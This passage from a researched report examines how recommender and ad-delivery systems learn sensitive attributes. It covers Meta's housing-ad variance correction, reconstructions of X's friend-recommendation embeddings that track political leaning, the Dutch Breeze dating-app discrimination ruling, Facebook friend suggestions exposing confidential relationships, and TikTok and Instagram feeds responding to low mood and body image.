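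Researchers call this outcome leveling down, and there were signs of it in the experiments. Across all 36 pairs, the ads run with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw the ad less. The two ads in each pair had to use separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so differences in competition for those audiences may explain some of these results. The team also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so evening out delivery doesn't inevitably reduce reach.

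Finally, an ad with a thousand views counts as much toward the targets as one with a million. Up to 19% of the larger housing ads could exceed the 10% limit for race, and Meta could choose which ones. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes audience figures, and found that the largest 19% received 79% of the views. The targets would not have prevented Meta from exempting its largest housing ads, though there is no evidence that it did.

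*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system covers only race and gender, although the government's complaint had also named religion, disability, family status and national origin. The system also doesn't account for combinations of attributes. An ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, could meet the targets for both race and gender without reaching any Black women.

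### After the settlement expired

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and neither the department nor Meta appears to have said publicly whether the Variance Reduction System is still running. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from late 2024.

The restrictions on advertisers are better documented. In May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers, still ruled out Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and financial ads. On July 9, twelve days after the oversight was due to end, the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas recorded that Meta's terms still required advertisers to declare such ads and accept limited targeting. But Meta could keep these rules and switch off the correction to delivery. Researchers could check whether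 it has done so by repeating the paired test, which costs $40 a pair.

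## X's friend recommender and users' political leaning

Nobody outside Meta can check how much its user embeddings reveal about race or gender. But two researchers approximated the embedding that X, formerly Twitter, uses to recommend friends, and checked whether it reflected users' political leaning.

### How follow data separate two camps

Six invented users each follow some of seven accounts, none of which are about politics. Ana, Ben and Chloe vote for the left, and Dan, Eva and Finn vote for the right, but the platform has no record of how they vote. A 1 means the user follows the account.

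| | Cycling | Theater | Vegan cooking | Hunting | Motor racing | Military history | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The platform can apply matrix factorization to this table, as in the Netflix contest. To predict whether a user follows an account, the method multiplies the user's first number by the account's, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the results. With two numbers each, this is the closest fit:

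| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 1 | 1 |
| Dan, Eva, Finn | 1 | −1 |
| Cycling, theater, vegan cooking | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hunting, motor racing, military history | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Weather | 1 | 0 |

Ana does not follow the cycling account yet. Her score for it is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and her score for hunting is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so a recommender would suggest cycling. Each voter's second number perfectly separates left-wing from right-wing voters, although no column records political leaning and the only goal was to reproduce the table.

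The split appears because it explains so much of the table. With one number each, the best fit has a total squared error of 8. A second number reduces this to 4. A third would reduce it only to 3, because the remaining error comes from individual quirks, such as Ana not following the cycling account.

The model doesn't learn such a number for a trait that explains little of what people follow. If Ana and Dan had diabetes, no one could tell from the two numbers, since Ana has the same pair as Ben and Chloe. A model with more numbers per user can capture weaker patterns, but it can't detect a trait that has no effect on behavior.

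*Co-Following on Twitter* (2014) found that comparing French parties by their followers gave a plausible political map, even though most of the accounts people follow are apolitical. The center-left and center-right parties were close together, and the Left Front and the far-right National Front were furthest from the center.

The political split can be spread over several numbers. Suppose left-wing voters have the pair (1, 0) and right-wing voters (0, 1), while the two political accounts have (2/3, 0) and (0, 2/3) and the weather account has (1, 1). The predictions are the same as before, but each camp now has its own number. Researchers therefore look for a *direction*, a weighted sum of the numbers that ranks users by the trait. In this example, it is the first number minus the second.

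### A recommender trained on shared links

To study this with real data, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained their own recommender in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* They started with 40,000 French Twitter users, chosen at random from 361,831 who followed several members of parliament. They counted how often each user linked to each website in up to 3,200 recent tweets. The data covered 23.5 million tweets and 426,014 websites.

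The team factored the table of users and websites into 12 numbers for each user and each website, which gave the most accurate predictions. On data held back from training, 35% of the recommender's top ten suggestions were sites the user had shared, compared with about 0.01% for random guesses.

The team took users' political leanings from an existing data set, which estimates people's left-right positions from the members of parliament they follow and is calibrated with political scientists' ratings of the parties. The recommender received only the link counts and none of this data.

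Two of the 12 numbers tracked political leaning. One was high for left-wing users and the other for right-wing users, as in the version of the example with a number for each camp. The team used a form of factorization that allows no negative numbers, so a single number could not be +1 for one camp and −1 for the other.

The researchers measured the effect by calculating how far the average user at each point on the left-right scale was from the overall average. The typical distance was 0.94 standard deviations for the left-wing number and 0.59 for the right-wing one. None of the 12 numbers exceeded 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. The websites fitted the same pattern, with outlets that an earlier study had classified as left-wing 1.77 standard deviations from the average on the left-wing number.

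Faverjon and colleagues chose people who follow politicians, and politics presumably explains more of what these people share than of what the average user shares. They also acknowledge that an observational study can't establish that users' political positions cause their positions in the embedding. The experiment does show that a simple recommender trained on one kind of behavior can learn numbers that correlate with users' politics. X's recommender is larger and uses other data, and outsiders can't see its numbers.

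### Reconstructing X's embedding

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, tried to work backward from the accounts X suggested in its "Who to follow" box, which reportedly leads to more than an eighth of all follows on the platform. Between January 2023 and May 2024, a browser extension recorded 2,549,008 of these recommendations to 682 volunteers in France. The researchers kept the 26,338 accounts that X had recommended to at least two volunteers. Including volunteers, the total was 26,509 accounts.

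X's engineers had published the general design. Each account has a list of 256 numbers, and so does each type of relationship, such as "follows". The score for a possible link is

score = (u + r) · t

where u is the user's list, r the relationship's and t the other account's. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results, as in the small example.

The researchers knew the formula but not the numbers in it, so they started with random ones and adjusted them repeatedly so that pairs of accounts with a real link scored high and made-up pairs scored low. The real links were 110,164 cases in which X had recommended an account to a volunteer and 4,441,670 in which one account followed another. For every real link they made up three false ones, some of them with friends of friends whom X had not recommended.

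They then tested the reconstruction on recommendations they had held back. Each comparison paired an account that X had recommended to a volunteer with a friend of a friend that it had not recommended. The reconstruction ranked the recommended account higher 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.700), while guessing would score 50%. Simple rules, such as recommending the friend of a friend with the most followers, scored between 42% and 47%. The reconstruction therefore captures only part of what X's system did.

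### Politics in the reconstruction

For each of several traits, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched the 256 dimensions for the direction that correlates most strongly with it.

| Trait | How the researchers estimated it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | Members of parliament the user follows | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | Members of parliament the user follows | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | Topics of the user's last 200 posts | 0.848 |
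| Popularity | Number of followers | 0.730 |
| Age | Software that reads profile photos, names and biographies | 0.562 |
| Gender | The same software | 0.384 |

Position along the direction accounts for about 79% of the variation in the left-right estimates (a correlation of 0.887), 32% of the variation in age and 15% in gender. Errors in the software's guesses probably lower the figures for age and gender, though its guesses agreed fairly well with what volunteers had said about themselves.

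The political direction captures more than age or gender. The order of all users along it, from left to right, correlated only weakly with their order along the age direction (0.172) and the gender direction (−0.275). Its strongest reported correlation was with popularity, at 0.404.

Only 8,249 of the 26,509 accounts had left-right estimates. To check the rest, the researchers looked at which accounts, words and hashtags were unusually common among users at each end of the direction, and concluded that these fit the political labels.

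### Removing the political direction

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then asked what the recommendations would look like without the political direction. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each account's list u with

u − (u · w) w

This sets everyone's position along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the small example, the second number would be set to zero. Ana's score would then be 1/3 for both cycling and hunting, and the squared error would rise from 4 back to 8.

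Removing one direction is not enough in 256 dimensions, because of redundant encoding. Another direction may still correlate with political leaning, though less strongly. The researchers therefore kept finding and removing directions until the strongest remaining correlation was no higher than chance would produce.

The researchers generated 50 recommendations per user from the original lists and 50 from the lists altered to remove political information. With the altered lists, the political spread of the recommended accounts increased by nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.477). The mix of topics the accounts posted about hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.948 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers concluded from this that removing the political information has little effect on relevance.

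That conclusion is too generous. The topic measure has only 19 broad categories, and one of them covers all news and social concerns. Replacing a left-wing commentator with a right-wing one would barely change the measure, although many users would care about the difference. No user saw the altered recommendations, so there are no data on whether anyone would have followed the accounts. The altered lists were also 20.6% less informative about which accounts X had actually recommended, which is a substantial loss.

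The procedure may also leave some political information in place. The researchers argue that it stops the recommender from using political leaning, because scores depend only on products of the lists. But suppose half the left-wing users are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while right-wing users are split between (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both camps average zero along every direction, so there is nothing to remove. A left-wing user at (1, 0) still scores 1 with others at the same point and 0 with everyone on the right, and would get only left-wing recommendations. The increase in political spread shows that the removal had an effect in the reconstruction, but not that it was complete. (Other methods of erasing attributes try to catch such patterns.)

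Faverjon and colleagues got the opposite result for diversity. When they reduced their recommender's two political numbers to zero, the recommended websites became less politically diverse, with mainstream sites replacing partisan ones. Accuracy also fell, by amounts ranging from 2 percentage points for right-wing users to 11 for far-left users.

The method of removal probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the small example had three numbers per user, one for each camp and one for what everybody follows. Setting both camp numbers to zero would give cycling and hunting a score of 0 and leave weather at 1, so everyone would get the weather account. Removing only the difference between the camps, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did, would give cycling and hunting equal scores. A platform that wanted to stop using political leaning would therefore have to choose between showing people more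 from the other side and showing them less politics from either side.

It is also unclear whether more diverse recommendations would be an improvement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite mixed evidence on polarization, including findings that exposure to the other side can increase hostility toward it.

### How far to trust the correlation

A search over combinations of the embedding's 256 numbers will find some correlation even with a trait unrelated to the embedding. Among the 8,249 users with political labels, each number would explain about 1/8,249 of the variation by chance, so all 256 would explain 256/8,249, or 3.1%. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 (√0.031). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this by shuffling the labels at random, and the correlation exceeded 0.194 only 1% of the time. Correcting for chance would lower the correlation from 0.887 to about 0.883, so chance explains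 little of it.

A more serious problem is that the political labels and the reconstruction both depend on who follows whom. The labels come from the members of parliament a user follows. In training the reconstruction, each recommendation counted 1.67 times as much as each follow, but there were 40 times as many follows, so follows made up about 96% of the total weight. If some of those members of parliament were among the 26,509 accounts, as seems likely, some of the same follows were used for both the labels and the reconstruction. The correlation therefore partly measures how well two summaries of the follow network agree.

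The result is still informative, since X's own embedding also used follows, but 0.887 is probably higher than the correlation with how people describe their own politics. The volunteers had placed themselves on a left-right scale, but the researchers used those answers only to check their labels. Comparing the answers with the political direction would be a cleaner test, although with a few hundred volunteers it would need a method that guards against fitting chance patterns.

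Two other results make it unlikely that the overlap explains everything. The researchers measured interest in news from posts rather than follows, and the correlation for that interest was almost as high. Faverjon's team took its political labels from follows but trained its recommender on links, and still found the political split.

The reconstruction may also differ from the embedding X used. X trained its embedding on likes, reposts and other actions as well as follows, and applied further rules after ranking, for example to vary the suggestions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti respond that if part of the data is enough for a recommender to learn users' political leaning, the full system can learn it too. This is a good argument that X's system could represent political leaning, but they did not observe X's embedding directly.

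Their robustness tests don't close this gap. They retrained the reconstruction under many conditions and scored how well each version matched the original, allowing for rotation and stretching, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Change | Match |
|---|---|
| New random starting numbers | 0.85 |
| Extra made-up recommendations, to imitate those seen on phones | 0.82–0.84 |
| 36.9% of the volunteers' follows removed | 0.80 |
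| Only recommendations before, or only after, May 1, 2023 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Only male volunteers | 0.65 |
| Only left-leaning volunteers | 0.61 |
| Only volunteers over 35 | 0.55 |

These tests show that the method gives similar answers when the data change moderately. The match is weaker for subgroups of volunteers, perhaps partly because each had fewer than 300 people. The method could still be consistently wrong about X, since none of these tests compares the reconstruction with X's own numbers or uses different political labels.

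Nearly all the accounts in the paper are ones that X chose to recommend, though the paper describes them as regular users. They had a median of 7,987 followers, and up to 30% had the verification badge that Twitter used to give to public figures and journalists. The 8,249 with political labels also had to follow at least three members of parliament. Such accounts' politics are probably easier to detect than those of someone with 50 followers who never posts.

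*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) provides direct evidence. Before the 2024 American election, researchers ran left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced test accounts on X. X mostly recommended like-minded users to the left- and right-leaning accounts, and a roughly even mix to the balanced ones. However, the test accounts had made their leaning obvious by following politicians and media.

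Together, these studies show that political leaning was very likely predictable from X's data. They contain no evidence that anyone at X set out to predict it, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the profiling inadvertent. The American test accounts and the 20.6% loss of information are good evidence that recommendations differed by political leaning, though the 20.6% figure would be more informative if compared with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The evidence that X's recommender represented political leaning internally is stronger than in the Netflix, Gmail or Facebook cases, but still indirect. European regulators would have to settle whether a direction that tracks political leaning legally counts as data about political opinions.

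### X's later recommender

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data end in May 2024, and X has since rebuilt much of its recommendation software. In the version of the "For You" feed that X documented in May 2026, one network turns a user's history into an embedding, and another does the same for every post. To find posts from strangers, the system picks those whose embeddings have the highest product with the user's. The older design used the same operation, so a political direction could form in the same way. A transformer then ranks the selected posts, and a search for directions in the embeddings would not reveal what the transformer does with political information.

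Faverjon and colleagues expect that using additional kinds of behavior would preserve the political split, because a person's politics also affects what they like and share. This is plausible, but neither study tested it on the new system. X's documentation lists "Who to follow" as one source of material for the feed but doesn't explain how the feature now chooses accounts.

Reading the code can't show whether the friend recommender encodes users' political leaning, because any political direction would be in the numbers the model learned in training. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says the feed could likewise have a political slant that nobody wrote into the code, if the model has learned that anger holds people's attention. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,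 researchers say* (2026) also thought the code X published that January did little to help outsiders understand how the platform works.

In August 2026, X also published its core ranking code and filters, along with a tool that shows users how the ranking system has affected their posts and account, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, an article on a German technology site. The May release may be more useful for studying political leaning, because it includes a small trained model with 256-number embeddings. Researchers could run this model on the histories of volunteers who have stated their politics, and check whether any direction in its embeddings corresponds to political leaning. The full-size model might give different results, and only X could test it.

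## Recommending people: the Breeze dating app and Facebook's friend suggestions

Most of the accounts X suggested in the French study already had thousands of followers, so they lost little if X left them out. A dating app suggests private individuals, and those it rarely shows get fewer dates. In 2023, the Dutch dating app Breeze told the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that its matching algorithm was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones.

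### How likes carry ethnicity into the ranking

Breeze had about 30,000 active users a month at the time. It has no chat. When two users like each other's profiles, the app prompts them to choose a time and place for a date and charges them for the match. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) reports that the app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. Unlike on Tinder, someone who dislikes the selection can't keep scrolling, so the algorithm's choices matter more.

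In 2023 Breeze's algorithm used the text of people's profiles and the record of who had liked whom. Breeze did not ask users about their ethnicity or let them filter by it, and it did not give the algorithm their photos.

Likes can reveal ethnic preferences even when a system has no data on ethnicity. Breeze's *Privacy statement* describes part of its matching method as "similar Users have also liked this profile". People who favor their own ethnicity will have similar records of likes, so the matcher will use the preferences of some to choose profiles for the others. *Dating through the Filters*, a paper on the ethics of dating apps, argues that such systems are likely to group people by race for this reason.

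Users may have an ethnic preference that they don't state or even know about. Dawoon Kang, a founder of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel, told BuzzFeed News that many users who say they have no ethnic preference show a clear one in their likes, often for their own ethnicity. In her remarks, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, she cited millions of matches but gave no percentages.

The matcher can disadvantage a group without detecting who belongs to it. If most users are light-skinned and slightly prefer light-skinned partners, dark-skinned users get fewer likes per view. An algorithm that favors popular profiles will then show them less often, whatever the reason they are less popular.

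### From a mild preference to an empty list

A hypothetical dating app chooses profiles to show a light-skinned user from 1,000 candidates, 900 of them light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned, and it aims to maximize matches. On average, people like 10% of the profiles from their own group and 8% of those from the other. A match requires both people to like each other, so this preference counts twice. The average chance of a match is 10% × 10% = 1% with a light-skinned candidate and 8% × 8% = 0.64% with a dark-skinned one.

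Some candidates are more popular than others. Suppose each group's chances are spread evenly from zero to twice the group's average, so up to 2% for light-skinned candidates and up to 1.28% for dark-skinned ones. The 324 candidates above 1.28% are then all light-skinned. If the app shows five candidates a day, those with the highest chances first, the user will see no dark-skinned profile for more than two months.

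On a real app, the two groups' chances of a match would overlap more at the top, so the effect would be smaller. But the example shows how an app can amplify its users' preferences. Dark-skinned candidates make up 10% of the pool. If the app showed profiles in proportion to their chance of a match, dark-skinned candidates would get 6.6% of the views (64/964). With strict ranking, they get none until the app has shown all 324 others.

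### The decision of September 2023

Breeze based its suspicion on a survey, in which some users had complained of too little ethnic diversity among their suggestions, and on its own check, which suggested that the app probably showed dark-skinned users less often. The company asked the institute whether it could legally adjust the algorithm, and how far it could raise these users' chances of a match.

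The institute, whose decisions are advisory, answered on September 6, 2023. It held that a dating app provides a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and that if the app works worse for one group, that group has less access to the service. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data indicating ethnicity. It did find indirect discrimination, because the apparently neutral algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. The institute said that users may prefer partners of a certain ethnicity, but that Breeze may not amplify those preferences.

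Breeze was therefore required, not just allowed, to correct the effect. It had worried that a correction might count as preferential treatment, which Dutch law permits only under strict conditions. The institute disagreed, explaining in a passage translated in Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* that the app would introduce dark-skinned users to others only as often as everyone else.

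The decision is weak evidence that the disadvantage existed, because the institute accepted Breeze's account of its algorithm without a statistical test. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that research on online dating in the United States and Europe supports the assumption that people tend to prefer their own ethnicity, but they had no data to check the effect on Breeze.

They also argue that the algorithm may have been legal. Indirect discrimination is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Helping people find dates is probably a legitimate aim, and Breeze could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions. The harder question would be whether another affordable algorithm could achieve this aim with less harm to dark-skinned users. Breeze offered no justification, so the institute did not examine one.

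### What equal exposure means

To correct a disadvantage, a company has to decide how to measure it. *Demographic parity* requires the app to show the average dark-skinned user as often as the average light-skinned user, which in the example means 10% of the views. The institute's phrase about introducing people as often as the other users suggests this standard. But its ban on amplifying preferences leaves open whether an app may reproduce them. If it may, 6.6% would be acceptable.

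Checking for parity can also flag a difference that harms nobody. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine one minority whose members find a partner after a single date and leave the app, and another whose members like to date several people first. The app will show the first group less because they leave sooner. Comparing only users who are equally active solves this problem, but people may become less active because the app rarely shows them, and the comparison would then hide that discrimination.

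A third standard, *equity*, gives each group exposure in proportion to its merit, usually measured by popularity. Applying this to dating implies that some ethnic groups deserve less attention than others, though the standard may be reasonable for books.

Later research for the institute, published under its Dutch name, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, also advises against relying on a formula. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) concludes that quantitative methods alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination, and recommends combining them with continuous monitoring and expertise from several fields.

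### The data Breeze did not have

All three standards require the company to know which users belong to which group, and Breeze had never asked. Without this information, Breeze avoided direct discrimination but could not measure indirect discrimination. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, in principle bans processing data that reveal ethnic origin. Meta faced less of an obstacle in the United States, where its 2022 settlement required it to estimate users' race.

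The GDPR allows Breeze to use ethnicity data if users explicitly consent, but those who consent may not be typical. Suppose half of an app's dark-skinned users are shown to other people 20 times a week and the other half 10 times, for an average of 15, while light-skinned users average 17. If 60% of the first half answer a question about ethnicity but only 30% of the discouraged second half do, the dark-skinned users who answer average 16.7. The company would then measure a gap of 0.3 instead of 2, if the light-skinned users who answer are typical of their group. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that voluntary answers are not enough unless the company can show they are representative. They find none of the GDPR's other exceptions suitable, and the EU's exception for testing AI systems for bias does not cover dating apps.

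They also see a benefit in the restriction, because a company with an official measure might adjust its system until the number looks right without reducing the harm. This is a fair warning, and the American settlement with Meta showed how much a target can leave out. But without any measurement, neither Breeze nor its users can tell whether a correction has worked.

The most promising option in their analysis is to reduce *popularity bias*, the tendency of recommenders to show popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. This doesn't require knowing anyone's ethnicity. One published algorithm gives priority to users with a low estimated chance of a match. Another makes every suggestion mutual, so if the app shows Anna to Bram, it also shows Bram to Anna. If every active user receives five suggestions a day, each is then also shown to five other users a day.

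De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that researchers still have to test whether such methods reduce discrimination in dating. At best, the methods would remove the discrimination caused by popularity bias. A matcher could still show dark-skinned users mainly to one another, even if it showed everyone equally often.

Breeze could also make changes outside the algorithm, such as advertising more to dark-skinned people or asking them what keeps them away. It used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have deterred some Muslims, but has since let couples choose where to meet.

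### What Breeze has done since

A year after the decision, Thomas Crul, the Breeze data analyst who had raised the problem, spoke about it at a conference in Amsterdam. The abstract of *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (Crul, 2024) mentions feedback from experts and an audit designed to comply with privacy law, but gives no results. Breeze does not appear to have published any results since, so it is still unknown whether the app disadvantaged dark-skinned users, or by how much.

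Breeze publishes a detailed description of its current system, last updated on November 18, 2026. Users can join communities on the app, some of them based on nationality or ethnicity. Breeze says it withholds the names and categories of these communities from the matcher because they could introduce bias. But when two users share a community, the matcher uses data on how often each has liked other members of that community. Breeze acknowledges that this can still reflect users' ethnic preferences.

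The system also now converts each profile's text and photos into an embedding and compares it with the average for profiles the user accepted before. This change could matter more, because if the embeddings reflect skin color, someone who has mostly accepted light-skinned people will be shown more of them. Breeze doesn't say whether it has checked for this. In 2023 the institute ruled out direct discrimination partly because the algorithm had no access to photos, so that part of its reasoning may no longer apply.

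Breeze also guarantees that when a user likes someone's profile, it will show that person the user's own profile. This resembles mutual suggestions and gives less popular users some exposure, though Breeze does not present it as a response to the case. Other rules disadvantage these users. New members mostly see profiles that are generally liked, and Breeze says it shows users with high match probabilities relatively often. It also sends fewer profiles to people who like a large share of those they get, which limits how much exposure a user can gain by liking more people.

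With users' explicit consent, Breeze now collects religion, political views, health and sexual orientation in optional profile fields, but it has no field for ethnicity. It therefore still has no direct record of users' ethnicity to measure the problem it reported.

### A psychiatrist's patients

Facebook's "People You May Know" feature also recommends people, but the harm there came from showing them. In August 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported for the news site Fusion on a psychiatrist she called Lisa. Lisa seldom used Facebook and said she had never shared her phone contacts with it, yet it began suggesting her patients to her as friends. One patient showed her his own suggestions. He didn't know the people on the list and guessed that they were also her patients, and Lisa recognized some of them as patients. Facebook showed another patient the profile of someone she had seen in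 the office elevator, and she learned that person's full name from it.

Lisa's patients included people with HIV and people who had attempted suicide. They could infer that the people Facebook suggested to them were also her patients because they knew Lisa was the connection. Facebook did not label anyone as a psychiatric patient, and it may not have known that Lisa was a psychiatrist.

Hill thought the most likely explanation was shared contacts. Many patients probably had Lisa's number in their phones, and Lisa had given the same number to Facebook. If patients let Facebook upload their address books, it could link each of them to Lisa and then suggest them to each other as people with a mutual acquaintance. This could happen even if Lisa never uploaded her own contacts. The same method would usefully introduce members of a running club who all have the coach's number.

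Location was another possible explanation, since the patients all visited the same office. Two months earlier, Hill had written about a father who attended a private meeting for parents of suicidal teenagers. The next morning, Facebook suggested another parent from the meeting as a friend, although the two had not exchanged contact details. A Facebook spokesperson first told Hill that location was one of the factors in friend suggestions. The company then retracted this, saying that it did not use location for the feature and had only briefly tested doing so at the city level.

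### Sex workers and their clients

In October 2017 Hill, by then at Gizmodo, reported on a sex worker she called Leila. Leila used a separate name, email address and phone number for work, and only her private identity had a Facebook account. Facebook's friend suggestions still included some of her regular clients. She feared they were seeing her account too, which would have revealed her real name.

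Leila herself described the suggestions she saw, but it is an inference that her account appeared on her clients' screens. Every explanation of what caused the suggestions is also an inference. A client might have obtained her private number, a contact they had in common might have linked them, or an app might have connected her two identities.

Facebook told Hill that the feature used more than 100 signals, but it publicly named only a few, such as mutual friends, shared workplaces or schools, and uploaded contacts. When the feature suggested that Hill befriend a great-aunt she had never met, Facebook refused to explain the connection, citing privacy. Facebook never publicly established what had caused the suggestions to Lisa's patients or to Leila, and outsiders could not determine the cause without Facebook's records.

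### Two kinds of evidence and harm

The people in Hill's reports could see the problem on their own screens. It is fairly certain, then, that Facebook exposed some confidential relationships, but a few cases can't show how often this happened, and some suggestions may have been coincidences. The suspected problem at Breeze is in an average over thousands of users. A dark-skinned user who gets few matches can't see how often the app shows her profile, or how often it would if she were light-skinned.

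There is no sign that either company intended to act on a sensitive attribute. Breeze users' ethnicity could probably be predicted to some degree from their likes and profile text, but nobody has published a measurement of this. It is plausible, but not established, that the matcher treated users differently by ethnicity, and nothing is known about how it represented ethnicity. If shared contacts caused Facebook's suggestions, the system would have stored the link between patient and psychiatrist directly, as an address book entry, and would not have needed to represent illness.

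The harms also differ in how a company can repair them. Breeze can start showing a user more often, although that doesn't give her back the dates she missed. Facebook can remove a suggestion, but a patient who has recognized another patient's name will still know it.

Collecting less data can protect people's privacy, but it can also make unequal treatment harder to detect. If Facebook had not accepted uploaded address books, it could not have linked patients through them. Breeze collected no ethnicity data, so it could not find out whether it was treating people equally.

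## Feeds that respond to body image and low mood

### What a pause tells a feed

Breeze's matcher learned from likes, which users give on purpose. A video or photo feed also learns from things people barely notice doing, such as pausing on a post, rewatching a video or swiping past it. The app times how long each post stays on the screen. If the feed's objective includes watch time, a long pause raises the predicted value of similar posts, whatever the user's reason for pausing.

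A teenager who dislikes her body may stop at a picture of a very thin model because it upsets her. In the log, this looks the same as a pause out of admiration. In Amnesty International's 2023 report *Driven into the Darkness*, a student in Manila with bipolar disorder says that if a video catches your attention, "even if you don't like it", TikTok will bring it back next time. He also says his feed stayed sad on days when he felt happy, much as the baby ads kept appearing after a pregnancy loss.

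Still, viewing times can follow a mood much faster than Facebook Likes, which Kosinski's team thought might reveal only long-term happiness. A TikTok user can scroll through several hundred videos in an hour. Researchers disagree about how much weight TikTok gives to watch time. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) treats it as the main influence on the feed. *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on software that learns to steer a feed toward a chosen topic and mood, cites a study in which likes and follows had the largest effect.

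### Meta's study of teenagers and body image

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then examined by hand a sample of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months. The study was internal until Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) described it. The full article, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle carried under the same title, gives these figures:

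| Share of what they saw on Instagram | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behavior, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The 223 teenagers made up 19% of the sample but saw about 43% of the content close to eating disorders, assuming everyone in the sample saw the same number of posts. This category covered posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

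Instagram bans posts that openly promote eating disorders, but not these. Meta's screening tools were designed to catch violations of its rules, and they missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not surprised, because Meta had only recently started building a tool to detect such content. Meta had almost no automatic way to find these posts, so it is unlikely that anyone had set the feed to favor them.

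The researchers warned that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect, and that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking the posts out. The survey asked about feelings after using Instagram, so the posts may also have caused the dissatisfaction that defined the group. Gender could affect both how teenagers feel about their bodies and which accounts they follow, and Reuters mentions no adjustment for it.

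Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenage Instagram users since July 2025.

Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust. She said it supported the idea that vulnerable teenagers "are being profiled by Instagram and fed more harmful content", and pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. Searching is therefore a less likely explanation, but teenagers can also bring such posts into their feeds by following certain accounts or pausing on certain pictures.

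*AutoLike* cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian center for young people with eating disorders. Of these, 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. The survey did not measure how often other teenagers see such content.

### Test accounts on TikTok

To study how feeds respond to low mood, researchers can assign viewing habits to test accounts, since they can't assign moods to teenagers. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated TikTok accounts and gave each a set of interests. The accounts never declared these interests and expressed them only by pausing on or rewatching certain videos, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. Marketing Magazine's *How TikTok's algorithm works* describes one account, kentucky_96, which paused on a video about mental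 health, swiped past several about breakups, then lingered over others about depression and anxiety.

Amnesty's 2023 study used 40 automated accounts, half posing as 13-year-olds in the United States and half in Kenya, along with three accounts that researchers ran by hand. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the work in France. Jamie and colleagues ran 30 accounts in the first week of January 2026. These are the results for the accounts that watched sad or mental health videos longest:

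| Test | Accounts | Time until such videos dominated or peaked | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 2021 | 1 | 36 minutes (224 videos) | 93% about sadness or depression |
| Amnesty, 2023, automated, US | 10 | Days 5 to 8, at an hour a day | 40–55% about mental health |
| Amnesty, 2023, by hand | 3 | 3 to 20 minutes | 57–72% about mental health |
| Amnesty, 2025, by hand | 3 | 15 to 20 minutes | Almost all about mental health, up to half sad or depressive |
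| Jamie and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Several days, at 40 videos a day | About 45% about mental health |

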